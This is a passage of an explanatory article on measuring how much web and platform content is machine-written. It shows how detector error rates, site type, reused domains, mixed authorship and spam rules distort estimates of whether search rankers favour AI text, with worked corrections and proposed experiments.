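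Social networks are harder to measure. Web crawlers can't read posts behind a login, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts, so Visokay and colleagues say their estimates don't apply to social platforms. Research cited by He and Govindan found that machine-written text grew sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit. Another study they cite found that users of a question-and-answer platform reacted to machine-written answers much as they did to human ones. If that holds elsewhere, a feed that ranks by reactions would show machine-written posts roughly in proportion to their supply. The rise of bots in Community Notes was also mainly due to supply. But people who ask a question want an answer, and they may react differently to machine-written posts from friends or public figures.

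### How detector errors change the figures

All of these measurements of text depend on detectors. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, r is the fraction of them that a detector catches and f is the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that 10% of pages are machine-written and that the detector catches all of them but also flags 4% of human pages. It flags

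10% + 90% × 4% = 13.6%

of all pages. (This matches the share in Bing's results only by coincidence.) More than a quarter of the flagged pages are human.

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

Graphite estimates that its detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of machine-written ones. Correcting its published shares for these errors gives the following percentages.

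| Articles | Flagged | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, first two pages of results | 14 | 10.3 |
| Google, first position | 7 | 2.9 |
| Cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity | 18 | 14.5 |

False positives therefore make the difference between first position and the average in Google's results look smaller than it is. The share of machine-written content in first position is half the average before correcting for them and less than a third of the average afterwards.

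A detector's error rates probably differ between kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues tested a detector called Open Pangram on English pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was machine-written. They had set it to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of these pages. The rate was 7.9% in the most central tier of sites and 2.7% in the least central. If search engines favour central sites, their results will produce a higher rate of false positives than the web as a whole.

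Detectors also miss some machine-written pages, which lowers the measured share, and misses are becoming more common with newer models. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with an updated commercial site builder, and their method recognised none of them as machine-written. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. If the best-written machine pages rank highest and are also missed most often, the measured share of machine-written pages among the top results will be too low.

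The detection threshold affects these estimates too. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl and flagged only 10% in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages a month later. The two teams probably used different thresholds, since Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 5.2% of English-only .com pages from before 2022.

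The choice of pages can change the figure just as much. When Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center counted only pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share rose from 10% to more than a third. Pew reports that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

### Why neither a low nor a high share settles the question

Even perfect detection of machine-written text wouldn't show whether a ranker has the source bias that Dai and colleagues found in laboratory tests, because machine-written pages are concentrated on obscure sites, which search engines may rank low for reasons unrelated to the prose. In the invented example below, the ranker is 20% more likely to show a machine-written page than a human-written one from the same kind of site.

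| Kind of site | Human pages | Machine pages | Human pages shown | Machine pages shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 900 | 100 | 90 | 12 |
| New | 500 | 500 | 5 | 6 |

Machine-written pages make up 600 of the 2,000 candidates (30%) but only 18 of the 113 pages shown (16%). The ranker favours machine-written pages on both new and older sites, but their overall share falls because most of them are on new sites, which are shown less often.

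Machine text can also benefit from a site's existing reputation. He and Govindan found that about two thirds of the mostly machine-written sites in Bing's results had archived pages from before 2023. Some had switched from human to machine writing, and others had been inactive until someone reused the address. One reused address had belonged to a non-profit research centre and now hosts generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Such pages may rank well because other sites linked to the address years ago.

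A high share could also reflect broader coverage. Among sites that had published steadily before ChatGPT, those that became mostly machine-written typically added new pages at 2.3 times their earlier rate, while the others slowed to 0.7 times theirs. A site with more pages will match more searches, including some for which no good human-written page exists.

In Graphite's Google sample, the share of articles that the detector confidently labelled machine-written also varied by topic, from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity. A study with more searches about productivity would therefore report a higher overall share even if Google ranked pages the same way.

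Mixed authorship also makes observed rankings harder to compare with the laboratory evidence. He and Govindan deliberately classify a site as not machine-written if a model has only polished its human text, so their comparison of ranks counts the web's nearest equivalent of Dai and colleagues' rewrites as human. In Law's sample, more than a quarter of the pages in the top three positions had between 20% and 50% machine text. A ranker that favoured polished prose might raise these pages, and a study that counted only mainly machine-written articles as machine content would treat their high ranks as a success for human writing.

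### Separating the ranker from the platform's rules

A platform's rules can reduce exposure to machine-written content even when its ranker would rank that content highly. The clearest case is Deezer, which has excluded more than 42 million machine-made tracks from recommendations since it launched its detector, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The small share of streams these tracks receive therefore can't show how the recommender would treat them if Deezer didn't exclude them. Listeners' tastes may also contribute to that small share, since Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey in which interest in AI music declined.

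Google objects to content made "with the primary purpose of manipulating ranking in search results", in words quoted by Law, but its spam policy doesn't target machine writing as such. Law argues that Google responds to low quality, which often accompanies AI use. Law bases this on the fact that machine-written pages become rarer only gradually towards the top of the results. If Google blocked all text that looked machine-written, we would expect a sharp cutoff.

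The gradual slope is evidence that Google has no blanket ban on machine text. The spam policy could still have a large effect, because sites that Google has removed don't appear in a sample of ranked pages. Law mentions sites that published machine-written pages in bulk, gained traffic quickly and lost most of it within months. The average impressions of surviving pages could stay level while sites like these gained and lost traffic.

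Separating these effects requires data on each stage. For machine-written pages compared with human ones,

relative exposure = relative indexing × relative ranking × relative survival under the rules.

Suppose that machine-written pages get 40% of the exposure of comparable human pages, that they are 0.82 times as likely to be indexed, as in Law's sample, and that the spam rules remove 60% of them but no human pages. The ranking factor is then 0.40 / (0.82 × 0.40) = 1.22, so the ranker favours machine-written pages by 22% even though people see much less of them.

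A search company could calculate this from its own logs. It would need a sample of pages whose authorship it knew without using a detector, along with each page's ranking score before any spam rules, the spam rules then applied to it, and its final position. Matching pages by site, age and topic would remove most other explanations. The company could also rerun old searches with the spam rules switched off and see which pages moved up. Deezer could do something similar by publishing its recommender's scores for the tracks it excludes.

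Publishers can run part of the test without a platform's help. A site could have a language model rewrite a random selection of its new articles, publish the rest as written, and track how each group ranks. Both groups would share the site's reputation and cover similar topics, so a consistent difference in rank would come from the rewriting. If the rewritten articles ranked lower, the publisher still couldn't tell whether the ranker had scored them lower or a spam rule had demoted them.
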